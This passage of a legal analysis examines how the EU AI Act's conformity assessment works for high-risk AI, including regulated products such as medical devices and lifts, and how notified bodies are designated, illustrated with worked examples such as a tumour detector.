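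This condition is the weakest part of the case. Authorities check few products, and people harmed by an AI system may not know they have reason to complain. A rejected applicant, for example, does not see how the software ranked everyone else. Internal control therefore omits the outside check before sale for the systems whose failures are hardest to notice afterwards.

The argument from expertise is also weaker for fundamental rights than for technical performance. Engineers may know their model thoroughly without knowing much about discrimination law or how a system affects disabled applicants. The provider chooses the test data, sets the acceptable difference between groups, and loses sales if the system fails, so even an honest team can convince itself that a borderline result is good enough.

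A notified body would reduce this conflict of interest but not remove it. According to Jacobs and colleagues, scholars have criticised the AI Act for entrusting assessments to private bodies under contract to the providers they assess. A body that depends on fees from its clients has some reason to keep them happy. Still, it must give reasons for its decisions and answer to a national authority, so it is a better check than the provider alone.

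The exception for biometrics does not fully address the concern about rights either. With a complete set of standards, the stadium company could choose internal control, although a false match would be just as unpleasant for the spectator. Under the rule, the notified body mainly substitutes for missing standards. This makes sense if the standards set clear and demanding limits on error rates, but much less if they let the provider set those limits.

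Internal control is defensible as a temporary arrangement, because requiring assessors who are not yet available would only keep systems off the market. For the longer term, Article 43(6) allows the Commission to extend Annex VII, or parts of it, to the other Annex III uses. The Commission could, for instance, require an outside review of the data and tests for recruitment software without audits of the whole company. Before doing so, it must consider how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

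Providers do not have to send their internal assessments to anyone, so evidence on how well internal control works will not accumulate by itself. Market surveillance authorities could obtain it by requesting a random sample of files in 2028 and repeating some of the tests.

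## AI inside regulated products

Makers of AI-based surgical robots, tumour detectors and lift door controllers follow the assessment procedures in their own product laws. Article 43(3) of the AI Act requires those assessments to cover the Act's high-risk requirements as well. The maker then signs a single declaration of conformity for both laws and affixes one CE marking.

These duties usually fall on the product's maker, even if another company built the AI. According to Jacobs and colleagues, a lift maker that buys a door controller is legally the controller's provider. The AI company still has the training data and test results, so Article 25(4) requires the two companies to agree in writing on what information, technical access and help the lift maker will get.

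How thorough the combined assessment is depends largely on the product law, and these laws differ a great deal.

### Modules A to H

Most of the laws in Section A of Annex I take their procedures from the eight modules in Decision 768/2008/EC:

| Module | Stage | Object of the check | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: internal production control | Design and production | Technical documentation and production | Manufacturer |
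| B: type examination | Design | Technical documentation and usually a specimen | Notified body |
| C: conformity to type | Production, after B | Match between products and approved type | Manufacturer |
| D: production quality assurance | Production, after B | Quality system for manufacturing and final testing | Notified body, with later audits |
| E: product quality assurance | Production, after B | Quality system for final inspection and testing | Notified body, with later audits |
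| F: product verification | Production, after B | Every product or a statistical sample | Notified body |
| G: unit verification | Design and production | One individual product and its documentation | Notified body |
| H: full quality assurance | Design and production | Quality system for design, manufacturing and testing | Notified body, with later audits |

Some modules have numbered variants. A1, A2, C1 and C2 add supervised product tests or random checks, which the manufacturer can often assign to an accredited in-house team instead of a notified body. D1, E1 and F1 do not require a type examination, and H1 adds a design examination to Module H.

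Modules C to F are meant to catch production faults, such as bad welds in a few of a factory's lift brakes. Software hardly has this problem, because every copy of a trained model is identical. Most faults in an AI system arise earlier, in the data and training, or later, in use. The modules that matter most for AI are therefore those in which a notified body looks at the design, by examining either the product (B and G) or the organisation that designs it (H).

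The Blue Guide, as quoted by Jacobs and colleagues, advises lawmakers that "the least onerous modules should be selected" given the type of product and the hazards involved. Under the EU's rules on protective equipment, for example, makers of gardening gloves may use Module A, while makers of breathing masks against toxic gas need Module B combined with either C2 or D.

Lawmakers made these choices when they wrote each product law, mostly without thinking of AI. If a manufacturer later adds a neural network to the product, the available modules usually stay the same. Jacobs and colleagues think this departs from the Blue Guide's principle, because AI can change the kind of hazard as well as its size.

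### Which products use which modules

Jacobs and colleagues used the Section A laws to build a table of product categories and procedures. A mark means that makers of that product may use that procedure, and numbers show which modules belong together. If a product has B and C2 marked as option 1, G as option 2 and H1 as option 3, its maker can choose from three routes. The table is based on legal texts, so it does not show which routes makers prefer or how well notified bodies do the work.

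All eight modules appear somewhere in Section A, though not in the two medical device regulations. For five other product groups, the mapping gives these routes with a notified body:

| Product | Routes without an audit of a quality system | Routes with one |
|---|---|---|
| Toys | B + C | None |
| Radio equipment | B + C | H |
| Protective equipment against the gravest risks | B + C2 | B + D |
| Gas appliances made in series | B + C2, B + F | B + D, B + E |
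| Cableway components | B + F, G | B + D, H1 |

Jacobs and colleagues found Module H1, the closest match to Annex VII of the AI Act, in only two Section A laws, those on lifts and cableways. Most other products can reach the market by a route fundamentally different from the one lawmakers designed for AI. Audits under Modules D and E cover only manufacturing and final testing, so the auditor may never ask how the manufacturer chose its training data.

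In their mapping, Jacobs and colleagues treat Module A1 as a procedure without a compulsory third party, and conclude that products eligible for it are not high-risk. But they note under their table for boats that the EU's boat directive rules out in-house testing for A1, which leaves only a notified body. Some smaller boats would then need a third party under every available option, so safety-related AI on board would be high-risk. The mapping also still places machinery in Section A, where it was until the 2026 amendment.

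### What the original rule left out

The original Article 43(3) gave a notified body assessing a regulated product most of the powers in Annex VII to examine an AI system, but left out the annex's assessment of the provider's quality management system. Under Modules B and C, the notified body would therefore examine the AI system without examining the provider's organisation.

Jacobs and colleagues consider such an assessment inconclusive. A system that continues to learn may get worse after the test, for instance by becoming more biased as its own outputs influence the data it learns from. A system that nobody can fully explain may behave unexpectedly in untested conditions. In both cases a lot depends on how the provider notices and corrects problems, and an assessor can only establish over time whether the provider follows its written procedures.

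The argument is strong for software that changes often but weaker for a door controller whose model stays fixed for ten years. A passenger could learn most of what matters from a good test of that controller, with hands, walking sticks and dogs' leads in the doorway, even if nobody can explain how the model works. But new kinds of wheelchair or pram could cause errors even in a fixed model, so the maker needs a way to learn of failures.

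Makers also have a practical reason to care about what an assessment leaves out. Jacobs and colleagues point out that CE marking gives no protection against product liability. A maker that chose the lightest assessment route may have little evidence in court about the part that failed.

In its 2025 proposal for the Digital Omnibus, the Commission tried to close the gap by requiring an assessment of the quality management system for Section A products as well. But it deleted the sentence that gave notified bodies their Annex VII powers over the AI system. If a manufacturer used Module H, which covers quality assurance, no one would have had to test or inspect the AI itself. Jacobs and colleagues objected that this would only reverse the weakness, because a company can have exemplary procedures and still have a model that fails to detect small children.

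### What Article 43(3) now requires

Parliament and the Council kept both halves. Under the text the European Union adopted in July 2026, the product law's own procedure still applies, along with these parts of Annex VII:

- **Point 3:** the assessment of the quality management system
- **Points 4.3 to 4.5:** the notified body's powers to examine the documentation, the data and the AI system itself
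- **Fifth paragraph of point 4.6:** the duty to retrain a system that failed because of its training data
- **Point 5:** the periodic audits

This answers the main objections to both the original rule and the proposal. A toy maker that uses Modules B and C now has its organisation audited, and a radio maker that uses Module H has its AI examined. In the recitals, the European Union calls the change a "technical correction", which rather understates it. Some makers that chose type examination to avoid audits of their quality system will now have them.

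Most of the parts of Annex VII that Article 43(3) omits concern the separate application and certificate, which a product maker doesn't need because the product's own certificate covers the AI. But Article 43(3) also omits point 4.7, under which a notified body assesses later changes to the AI system. This probably does little harm, because product laws have their own rules on changes and a substantial modification still requires a new assessment, but it means the maker has to check two laws to find out which updates to report.

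A larger gap remains for makers who avoid a notified body by applying harmonised standards, as the maker of the AI toy car hopes to do. Points 3 and 5 describe the work of a notified body, which these makers do not use. The sensible reading is that the maker assesses its own quality management system, which would mean that no outsider examines the organisation or the AI before sale.

Lawmakers also did not address the complaint that product laws decide which AI counts as high-risk. The improved assessment helps only once a product is classed as high-risk.

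### A tumour detector under two laws

Suppose the manufacturer of the tumour detector, a class III medical device, chooses the assessment route that covers both its quality management system and its technical documentation.

*MDCG 2025-6* (2025) is joint guidance on such products, published by the European Commission and endorsed by two groups of member state representatives, the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG) and the AI Board. It is not binding and does not represent the Commission's official position. It predates the amendment, so its description of Article 43(3) and its starting date of August 2027 are out of date, but its advice on combining the two laws still holds.

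As MDCG (2025) notes, Article 11(2) of the AI Act requires a single set of technical documentation. The company's medical device file already describes the software's architecture, its risks and the clinical evidence. The company adds the further information the AI Act requires, such as the origin of the training scans, bias checks, logging functions and human oversight measures.

The company keeps a single quality management system by adding the subjects of Article 17 to the one it already runs for medical devices. It might add a check of training data to its design procedure and start collecting the software's logs from hospitals as part of its complaints procedure. The European Union confirms in the amendment's recitals that providers may combine the systems this way.

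The company can also use one risk management process, but it has to widen it because the AI Act covers fundamental rights as well as health. The two laws sometimes need careful reconciling. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt a system, but for a highly autonomous surgical robot, MDCG warns against a design that lets someone put the patient at risk by intervening at a critical moment. Article 14 allows for this because it describes a stop that brings the system to a safe state, and stopping the robot while it is closing an artery would not do that.

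**One assessment.** The company reports that its software found the tumour in 468 of 500 scans from patients with lung cancer, or 93.6%, against a target of 90% that it had set beforehand. These figures are invented. The notified body sorts them by type of scanner:

| Scanner | Scans | Tumours found | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer models | 400 | 388 | 97% |
| An older model | 100 | 80 | 80% |

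The company intends the software for all these scanners, so the result is a problem under both laws. Under the Medical Devices Regulation, the clinical evidence does not support the claimed performance on the older model. Under Article 10 of the AI Act, the training data was not sufficiently representative because it had hardly any scans from that model. MDCG lists "measurement inputs" among the characteristics that the data should represent, along with patients' age, sex, ethnicity and medical condition.

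Before it applies again, the company has to either retrain the software or narrow the intended purpose to the newer scanners, since the data has to suit that purpose. If it narrows the purpose, it would lose some hospitals as customers and would have to deal with the foreseeable risk that a radiologist uses the software on scans from older machines.

The notified body may not want to rely only on scans the company picked. Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, writes in *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that its members will need access to makers' data and, if necessary, to high-quality independent data for additional tests. Scans from a hospital that had no part in developing the software would be a much harder test than the company's own scans.

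Once the software passes, the notified body issues its certificate under the Medical Devices Regulation. The company does not need a second certificate for the AI Act.

### Where the medical procedure is thinner

A less risky product from the same company would get less scrutiny, because notified bodies only sample the technical documentation for devices in classes IIa and IIb. Before issuing a certificate, they must examine the file of at least one representative device per category in class IIa, or per generic device group in class IIb. According to the MDCG, these sampling rules also apply to high-risk AI. If the company had ten class IIa programs in one category, nine could go on sale before anyone outside the company had read their files.

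Sampling works well for catheters that differ only in length but much less well for trained models, because two programs in the same category can have different training data and different faults. Both the old and new versions of Article 43(3) call for an examination of the documentation, and neither mentions sampling. MDCG's reading is defensible, since the AI Act was supposed to leave the product procedures intact, but it reopens part of the gap that lawmakers closed for Module H. The Commission could close it again by stating in guidance that each separately trained model counts as its own sample.

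Devices that hospitals build for their own use get even less scrutiny. Under certain conditions, a health institution may make a device for use only on its own premises without involving a notified body. MDCG concludes that AI in such a device is not high-risk, although other parts of the AI Act, such as the bans on certain AI practices, still apply. A university hospital could therefore develop its own tumour detector and use it on thousands of patients without meeting Articles 9 to 15, while a company selling the same software would have to meet them all. MDCG recognises that such devices can be risky and has promised further guidance.

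The two laws are more consistent on planned updates. Changes that the notified body assessed in advance are not substantial modifications under the AI Act, and according to MDCG they should not count as changes to the certified device under the Medical Devices Regulation either. Unplanned updates are harder because the AI Act's concept of substantial modification is independent of the medical rules on changes, and MDCG is waiting for the Commission's guidelines before explaining how the two relate. Until then, the company has to assess each unplanned update under both laws.

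### Machinery leaves Section A

Before the amendment, a factory robot that uses AI to stop when a worker comes near would have followed the same path as the lift controller. The European Union has now moved the Machinery Regulation to Section B of Annex I, citing its overlap with the AI Act and the specific nature of the sector. The Act's high-risk requirements therefore no longer apply directly to the robot.

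The requirements are supposed to apply to machinery through the Machinery Regulation instead. The Commission must adopt delegated acts that add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of that regulation. These must reflect the AI Act's high-risk requirements and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. They must apply by 2 August 2028, the day the AI Act's own rules start for Section A products. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers may rely on the AI Act's standards for the presumption of conformity.

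Machinery law was ahead of most product laws in how it treats machine learning. According to Jacobs and colleagues, it requires a third party to assess machines and components whose safety functions rely on machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". They welcome this as a partial remedy for the AI Act's reliance on old risk classes. However, the wording may not cover models that stay fixed after training, which many safety systems will use because they are easier to test.

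After the move, the new delegated acts can add requirements to the Machinery Regulation, but the amendment does not let the Commission use them to change the regulation's assessment procedures. In the mapping, machines that always need third-party assessment can use Modules B and C, Module G, or Module H. With B and C, a notified body could check the new quality management requirement once, but would have no general duty to return for audits. With H, it would audit the organisation, but no equivalent of points 4.3 to 4.5 would guarantee that it examined the AI closely. The two weaknesses that lawmakers corrected for toys and radio equipment may therefore remain in machinery, where a failure can cause serious injury. The Commission can reduce the problem by drafting detailed requirements on data and testing, but only Parliament and the Council can add the missing audits.

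### How much overlap to remove

For products that stay in Section A, lawmakers chose the more selective approach of Article 2(13), which lets the Commission reduce AI Act duties where a product law already imposes matching ones. The delegated acts due by 2 August 2027 can limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, but must not lower the overall level of protection. They must name the AI systems, the duties concerned and the conditions. The delegated acts on machinery are separate.

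Article 43 is not on the list, so the Commission cannot use this power to abolish the assessment. It could still reduce what the notified body assesses, for example by limiting Article 17 for medical devices.

Makers will not have long to adjust. If Parliament or the Council extended the period for objections, an act adopted on the last permitted day might not enter into force until February 2028, six months before the rules apply. By then, the company with the tumour detector would have finished most of its file.

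The medical device industry wanted AI requirements moved fully into the product laws, which would have given medical technology a single route to compliance. Its trade association, MedTech Europe, reports that Parliament favoured this. The Council insisted on keeping both sets of rules, and prevailed. There are good arguments for the industry's position. Even with one file and one assessment, engineers have to work with two sets of definitions, and a small company may spend money on matching provisions between the two laws when it would be better spent on collecting scans. Notified bodies that specialise in medical devices also understand how a missed tumour can harm a patient.

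But the case for AI-specific checks is the same whoever carries them out. MDCG states that the medical device regulations do not explicitly address risks specific to AI. The European Union likewise maintains in the amendment's recitals that the AI Act complements the product laws "without duplicating them". If that is right, the Commission will find little to remove under Article 2(13). The most likely candidates are duties such as keeping a quality management system and technical documentation, because the product laws already require much the same work. Most of those laws have no close equivalent to the duties to examine training data for bias and to log events.

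A useful test for each proposed cut would be whether the product law alone would have revealed the fault. Clinical evidence might well have revealed the tumour detector's trouble with older scanners. Toy safety rules are mainly about injuries and poisons, so they would be less likely to reveal that a toy's voice control does not respond to children with a speech impairment.

For medical devices, the Commission may avoid this case-by-case work altogether. *A Single Regulatory Framework for AI‑Enabled Medical Devices* (St John Lynch, Loughran et al., 2026) describes the Commission's December 2025 proposal to move both medical device regulations to Section B, as part of a wider reform of those laws. Team-NB thinks the choice of section makes little difference to what developers have to achieve, because lawmakers would transfer the AI requirements into the medical rules. That depends on how completely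 they transfer those requirements, and on whether they also transfer the testing and audit rules, which they did not do for machinery.

TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's TÜV testing companies, opposes the move. Its *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), published in September, warned that medical devices might leave the AI Act as a by-product of the wider reform. Many of the association's members would keep certifying medical devices under either arrangement, so commercial interest does not fully explain the objection.

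Parliament's health committee voted on the reform on 3 December 2026. *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, a report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, says the committee largely kept the Commission's proposal, with some changes. TÜV-Verband responded the same day that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients, which suggests that the move to Section B survived in some form. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the final text. Until they do, the tumour detector's provider should prepare for the AI Act to apply directly from August 2028. Most of that work, especially the evidence on data and performance, would also be needed under a medical law with equivalent requirements.

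## Who may certify and how a notified body is designated

The makers of the tumour detector and the lift door controller need a notified body, and so does the company with the stadium software while the standards are missing. A certifier becomes a notified body by applying to a public authority in its own country and passing that authority's checks. The Commission and the other member states can then object.

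Suppose a laboratory in Porto has spent years testing face-recognition systems for airports and now wants to certify them under the AI Act. It would have to follow the procedure in Articles 28 to 33.

### The notifying authority

Each member state must have at least one notifying authority, which assesses, designates and monitors certifiers. According to the European Commission's *Article 28*, a page in its online edition of the Act, a state may leave the assessment and monitoring to its national accreditation body. The notifying authority may not sell assessments or consultancy, and the officials who examine an applicant may not decide on its application.

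Where their work calls for it, the authority's staff must have expertise in fields such as AI and law, including the supervision of fundamental rights. An authority that has spent decades approving lift inspectors probably has little of this expertise.

Under Germany's plan, described in the Bundesnetzagentur's *Notification*, the authorities already responsible for each product law also take on the AI Act's tasks, unless German legislation provides otherwise. The Bundesnetzagentur, the country's network regulator, already approves certifiers of radio equipment, so it also handles AI in that equipment. These authorities know the certifiers well, but the arrangement spreads scarce AI expertise over several offices.

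### What the applicant sends in

The laboratory has to apply in Portugal because it is established there. It cannot apply to whichever authority seems most lenient, although a large certification group could open a subsidiary in another country.

Under the European Commission's *Article 29*, the application describes the assessment work the laboratory wants to do, the modules it would use and the types of AI system it claims to be competent to assess. The laboratory must attach any accreditation certificate showing that it meets the Act's requirements for notified bodies. Without one, it must give the authority enough documents to check that it meets those requirements and continues to meet them. A body already designated under other EU product laws adds the documents for those designations, and may reuse them to speed up the procedure.

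Accreditation is therefore optional, but an applicant without it has to wait longer at the end of the procedure.

### Independence, competence and insurance

The European Commission's *Article 31* sets out the requirements. The laboratory must be independent of the provider whose system it assesses, of the provider's competitors, and of any other company with an economic interest in the system. Its managers and assessors may not be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, except for using systems the laboratory needs for its own operations. They also may not offer services, especially consultancy, that could conflict with their independent judgement.

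Assessment and consultancy can be hard to tell apart. If the laboratory finds that the stadium software misidentifies older women because the training data contains too few of them, Annex VII obliges it to explain this to the company. If the laboratory then sold the company a plan for collecting better data, it would later have to judge its own advice.

Past work can also create a conflict of interest. For example, the laboratory may have helped a developer tune a face-recognition system for an airport two years ago. Article 31 sets no waiting period after such work, so the notifying authority has to decide how long the conflict lasts.

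The laboratory must always have enough administrative, technical, legal and scientific staff available who know the relevant types of AI, data and computing, as well as the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. The people who best know how to attack a face-recognition model often work for companies that build such models, and the independence rules prevent the laboratory from using them while they work there.

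Article 31 does not expressly require notified bodies to have expertise in fundamental rights, although Article 28 requires it of the notifying authority's staff. A notified body still needs some of this expertise to assess human oversight or bias in the data, but an applicant with excellent engineers and one product-safety lawyer could argue that it meets the wording of Article 31.

A notified body may hire outside specialists if the provider agrees. Article 33, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the notified body to make sure that a subcontractor meets the requirements of Article 31, to inform the notifying authority, and to take full responsibility for the subcontractor's work. It must also have enough expertise of its own to evaluate that work, so it can't, for example, leave all the technical judgment about a face recognition system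 to a university department.

The laboratory also needs "appropriate" liability insurance, unless the state assumes the liability or carries out the assessment itself. The Act sets no minimum sum. Insurers have long records of failed lifts and pressure vessels but almost none of wrongly certified AI, so they may charge a small laboratory a high premium or exclude some of the most important risks.

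Finally, the laboratory needs suitable cybersecurity and strict confidentiality rules, because it may hold a client's training data and occasionally the model itself, which would make it an attractive target for thieves.

### Why accreditors prefer EN ISO/IEC 17065

Accreditation bodies assess certifiers against a family of international standards, each written for one kind of work. Jacobs and colleagues list four that matter here:

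| Standard | Written for |
|---|---|
| EN ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies |
| EN ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Bodies that audit and certify management systems |
| EN ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories |
| EN ISO/IEC 17065 | Bodies that certify products, services and processes |

The Porto laboratory probably has accreditation under EN ISO/IEC 17025, since it runs tests, but Annex VII asks for more than testing.

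European co-operation for Accreditation (EA), the association of Europe's accreditation bodies, recommends EN ISO/IEC 17065 for this work. According to Jacobs and colleagues, EA reasons that Annex VII involves both an audit of the quality management system and an examination of technical documentation, which belongs to product certification. A body accredited only under EN ISO/IEC 17021-1 could judge whether the stadium company has good procedures for testing its model, but not whether the model works.

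The recommendation is non-binding guidance for accreditors where neither the EU nor a member state has chosen a standard. Jacobs and colleagues found that neither had done so for Annex VII. A Portuguese authority could accept other evidence, but it would have to convince the other member states that the evidence is good enough.

EA also prefers EN ISO/IEC 17065 for most procedures in the product laws. The main exception is Module H, in which the certifier audits the maker's quality system. For Module H, EA often recommends EN ISO/IEC 17021-1, with the added requirement that auditors know the product well enough to make professional judgements about it. Jacobs and colleagues consider this combination adequate.

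In three cases EA recommends the inspection standard, EN ISO/IEC 17020, although inspection bodies lack the competence to audit a quality management system. Jacobs and colleagues see no danger in this. They think two of the cases, Module A1 for boats and Module A2 for pressure equipment, do not require a third party, so the AI would not be high-risk. The third, the final inspection of lifts, always comes with Module H1, for which EA recommends EN ISO/IEC 17065.

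The argument is weakest for boats, because some smaller boats may need a notified body under Module A1. Since the 2026 amendment, the assessment of such a boat would have to include the maker's quality management system, which an inspection body is not accredited to audit.

Under the European Commission's *Article 32*, the authority presumes that a certifier satisfies Article 31 if it meets a harmonised standard referenced in the Official Journal, as far as that standard covers the requirements. Providers benefit from a similar presumption. EN ISO/IEC 17065 applies equally to certifiers of many other products and services, so it can't specify what someone needs to know to test a neural network. The accreditation body has to examine that knowledge separately, and the value of a certificate depends on how well it does so.

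### Notification and the objection period

Once the Portuguese authority is satisfied, it notifies the Commission and the other member states through the Commission's electronic tool. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 30* states that an authority may notify only bodies that have met the requirements of Article 31. The notification gives full details of the laboratory's activities, modules and types of AI system. If the notification is not based on an accreditation certificate, the authority must also send documents proving the laboratory's competence, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 30*.

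The laboratory still cannot start work as a notified body. The Commission and the other states have two weeks to object if the laboratory has an accreditation certificate and two months if it does not. If any of them objects, the Commission consults the states involved and the laboratory, then decides whether the designation is justified. The Act sets no deadline for that decision.

Two weeks is too short for a foreign authority to examine a laboratory thoroughly, so in practice the other states rely on the accreditation. The system works only if states trust one another's accreditation bodies. A certificate from the Porto laboratory would be valid in Finland even if nobody there had examined the laboratory.

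The waiting period also affects the stadium company, which wants its certificate by 2 December 2027. If an assessment takes six months, the shorter end of Spain's recent average for medical devices, it has to begin by 2 June 2027. The authority would then have to notify an accredited laboratory by about 19 May, or one without accreditation by about 2 April. A twelve-month assessment would have to begin by 2 December 2026.

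### The codes that define a certifier's scope

A designation covers only certain kinds of AI. The European Union added Annex XIV to the AI Act in 2026 to describe these kinds uniformly, using 22 codes in three groups. AIP codes cover regulated products, AIB codes cover biometric uses, and AIH codes cover technologies.

| Code | What it covers |
|---|---|
| AIP 0102 to AIP 0112 | AI under the eleven product laws in Section A of Annex I, one code per law, such as 0102 for toys, 0104 for lifts, 0106 for radio equipment and 0111 for medical devices |
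| AIB 0201 | Remote biometric identification |
| AIB 0202 | Biometric categorisation |
| AIB 0203 | Emotion recognition |
| AIH 0101 | Symbolic AI, expert systems, and systems based on search and optimisation |
| AIH 0201 to AIH 0204 | Machine learning on structured data (0201), signals and audio (0202), text (0203), or images and video (0204) |
| AIH 0205 | Systems that learn from their environment |
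| AIH 0301 | Generative AI, including systems based on general-purpose AI models |
| AIH 0401 | Other emerging technologies, including agentic AI |

The product codes start at 0102 because 0101 would have covered machinery, which the same amendment moved to Section B. If Parliament and the Council move medical devices there too, AIP 0111 will no longer cover any products.

Applicants must use these codes to state which AI systems they want to assess. The annex's structure suggests that a body needs both a code for the product or use and a code for the technology, although the annex does not expressly say so. Assessing a vision model used in a lift, for example, requires knowledge of both lifts and vision models.

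Suppose a large certifier in Vienna, already a notified body for lifts and medical devices, applies for the following scope: AIP 0104, AIP 0111, AIB 0201, AIH 0202 and AIH 0204. The codes would let it assess some systems and not others:

| System | Codes needed | Within the scope? |
|---|---|---|
| Stadium face recognition | AIB 0201, AIH 0204 | Yes |
| Tumour detector for lung scans | AIP 0111, AIH 0204 | Yes |
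| Lift door controller that uses sensor signals | AIP 0104, AIH 0202 | Yes |
| Camera-based brakes for a toy car | AIP 0102, AIH 0204 | No, toys are missing |
| Software that infers shoppers' emotions from their voices | AIB 0203, AIH 0202 | No, emotion recognition is missing |
| Tumour detector rebuilt on a general-purpose model | AIP 0111, AIH 0301 | No, the technology is missing |

The last row shows a problem that makers of physical products seldom have. A company can replace the model inside its software within months without changing the product's name or purpose. If the new model belongs to a different technology code, the certifier that knows the product best may no longer be allowed to assess it. A maker planning such a change should check the certifier's codes before development begins.

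The boundaries between the technology codes are also unclear. AIH 0401 covers emerging technologies "not covered by other codes, including Agentic AI". Most AI agents run on general-purpose models, which AIH 0301 already covers, so on a literal reading few agents would be left for AIH 0401. A certifier that wants to assess agents would be wise to apply for both codes. It is also hard to see how an authority can verify competence in "emerging" technologies in general, since technologies that emerge next year may require skills that nobody can yet examine.

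Annex XIV lists the technologies separately from the products. If the Viennese certifier's image experts know only medical scans, someone reading the codes alone could still conclude that it can assess cameras in lifts. The notifying authority can prevent this by describing the limits in the notification, which has to contain full details anyway.

The Commission may add, withdraw or move codes by delegated act when technology changes. That takes at least several months, because Parliament and the Council have time to object, and certifiers then have to apply for the new codes.

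### One application for product certifiers

The Viennese certifier has already proved its independence and organisation to the authorities responsible for lifts and medical devices. The 2026 amendment is meant to spare it from doing so again. Under the new Article 28(8), as given in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a body can use a single application and a unified assessment for both the AI Act and a Section A product law. Both new and existing notified bodies may use this procedure.

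The option exists only where the product law itself provides for such an application and assessment. The AI Act cannot create the procedure on its own, so a certifier has to check the product law first.

Under the same paragraph, however, a certifier designated under several Section A laws has to apply only once under the AI Act, and its AI Act designation then applies to all of those laws. The Viennese certifier would need only one application to cover AI in both lifts and medical devices.

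This is sensible for questions such as insurance and impartiality, which have the same answer for every product. But competence can vary by product. A body may understand AI in lifts and know nothing about AI in toys, and Annex XIV limits a designation to the types of AI system concerned. The best way to reconcile the two rules is probably to require a single application that lists every product and technology code, with evidence for each.

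A body that uses the unified procedure applies to the notifying authority for its product law. Under Article 28(9), that authority also handles the AI Act part of the application unless the member state names another one. This resembles the German plan. But a certifier of lifts and medical devices may already answer to two authorities in the same country, and the amendment does not specify which of them should receive its single application.

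### The transition to January 2028

The Viennese certifier may be able to assess AI in lifts and medical devices under its existing notifications until it obtains an AI Act designation. The original Article 43(3) allowed this and set no deadline for applying under the AI Act. The amended version still allows it but requires such bodies to apply by 28 January 2028.

A certifier notified under a product law has this power only if someone assessed, during that notification, whether it meets four paragraphs of Article 31. Two of them cover independence, and the other two cover integrity, competence and staff, including staff who know AI and data. An older notification for lifts will usually show that the certifier is independent of lift makers, but is much less likely to show that anyone checked its knowledge of machine learning. Many existing notified bodies may therefore lack the power until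 an authority has examined that knowledge.

Annex XIV appears to go further and rule out the power. Its introduction states that only bodies designated in accordance with the AI Act may carry out conformity assessments, and unlike a recital, an annex is binding. But Article 43(3) is the more specific rule, and the annex is meant to describe the scope of bodies notified under Article 30. Reading "only" as a limit on those bodies allows both provisions to have effect.

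Recital 18 and Article 43(3) differ on how long existing bodies may assess AI. Under Recital 18, they should have this power "for 18 months from 27 July 2026", which suggests that it ends in late January 2028. Article 43(3) gives them the power without an end date and separately requires them to apply by 28 January 2028.

The difference matters because the AI Act's duties for products start on 2 August 2028, a little over six months later. Suppose the Viennese certifier applies in January 2028 and the authority is still working on the file in August:

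| Certifier's position on 2 August 2028 | Under the wording of Article 43(3) | Under recital 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Designated under the AI Act | May assess | May assess |
| Applied in time, still waiting | May assess if it meets the condition | May not assess |
| Applied in time, refused | Unclear, but the power has probably ended | May not assess |
| Did not apply in time | Unclear, but the power has probably ended | May not assess |

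The article's wording should prevail for a certifier that is still waiting, because the Court of Justice has repeatedly held that a recital cannot justify departing from the law's provisions. The recital's version would also make little practical sense. The power would exist only while no product maker was obliged to use it and would end shortly before the first one was, so it would help only makers who wanted their assessments early.

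Lawmakers would have had to write into the article that the power ends. This is true even if they chose a date six months before the duties began so that certifiers would first have to prove their knowledge of AI, which is a respectable policy.

Manufacturers bear much of the risk, since a competitor or an authority could challenge a certificate from a body that was still waiting for designation. The tumour detector's manufacturer should ask its certifier for proof that it meets the condition and for the date it applied for designation. The contract should also settle what happens to the file and the fees if the authority refuses the designation during the assessment.

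The Act gives the notifying authority no deadline for its decision. If a certifier applied on the last day without accreditation, the authority would have to decide by about 2 June 2028 for the two-month objection period to end in time. That leaves the authority roughly four months, possibly while it handles many similar applications. Certifiers of medical devices nevertheless have a reason to wait, because much of the work on an AI Act application could prove unnecessary if lawmakers move those devices to Section B.

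### Public authorities as certifiers

The stadium company may normally choose any notified body designated for its kind of system. It cannot choose if it sells face recognition to the police, because under the European Commission's *Article 43*, the market surveillance authority takes the place of the notified body when police, immigration or asylum authorities, or EU institutions will use a biometric system.

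For police and migration systems, member states must give this role to a data protection authority or another equally independent authority. For EU institutions, the European Data Protection Supervisor has this role. These authorities act as notified bodies directly under the Act, apparently without applying for designation.

The rule keeps sensitive police systems away from private companies, and the certifier does not depend on fees from its clients. But a data protection authority that knows surveillance law well may never have measured a false-match rate on 20,000 faces. The authority also has to supervise the system after sale, so if the system fails, the authority may have to conclude that its own assessment was wrong.

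The authority has a role only under Annex VII, so once the standards for biometrics are complete, a provider could avoid the authority's assessment by choosing internal control, even for a system meant for the police. The Act also does not explain what happens if a company sells identical software to a stadium and a police force. Read literally, it would require the authority to assess the system because some of the intended users are police, so the company may prefer to offer two separate products.

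The Commission is the other public certifier. Recital 35 of the amendment makes it responsible for assessing systems supervised by the AI Office, the Commission department that oversees general-purpose AI. These are mainly systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the general-purpose model they are built on. They also include AI in very large online platforms or search engines. The first category excludes AI in regulated products, so most of the systems that need this kind of assessment will be biometric.

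Under Article 75(1e), the Commission must entrust the testing to a notified body designated under the AI Act, which then acts on the Commission's behalf. If the body does the job badly, the Commission can withdraw the task immediately.

The provider pays the notified body directly but apparently does not choose it, so a notified body can't win the work by being lenient. The article does not specify who signs the certificate.

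A company seems to fall under both arrangements if it trains its own general-purpose model and sells the police face recognition based on it. The exceptions to the AI Office's powers mention systems provided *by* law enforcement authorities, not *to* them. Recital 31 favours leaving systems with specific sectoral supervision to national authorities, which suggests that the data protection authority would be responsible. The company would still be wise to get a written answer from both the AI Office and the data protection authority.

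### Whether there will be enough certifiers

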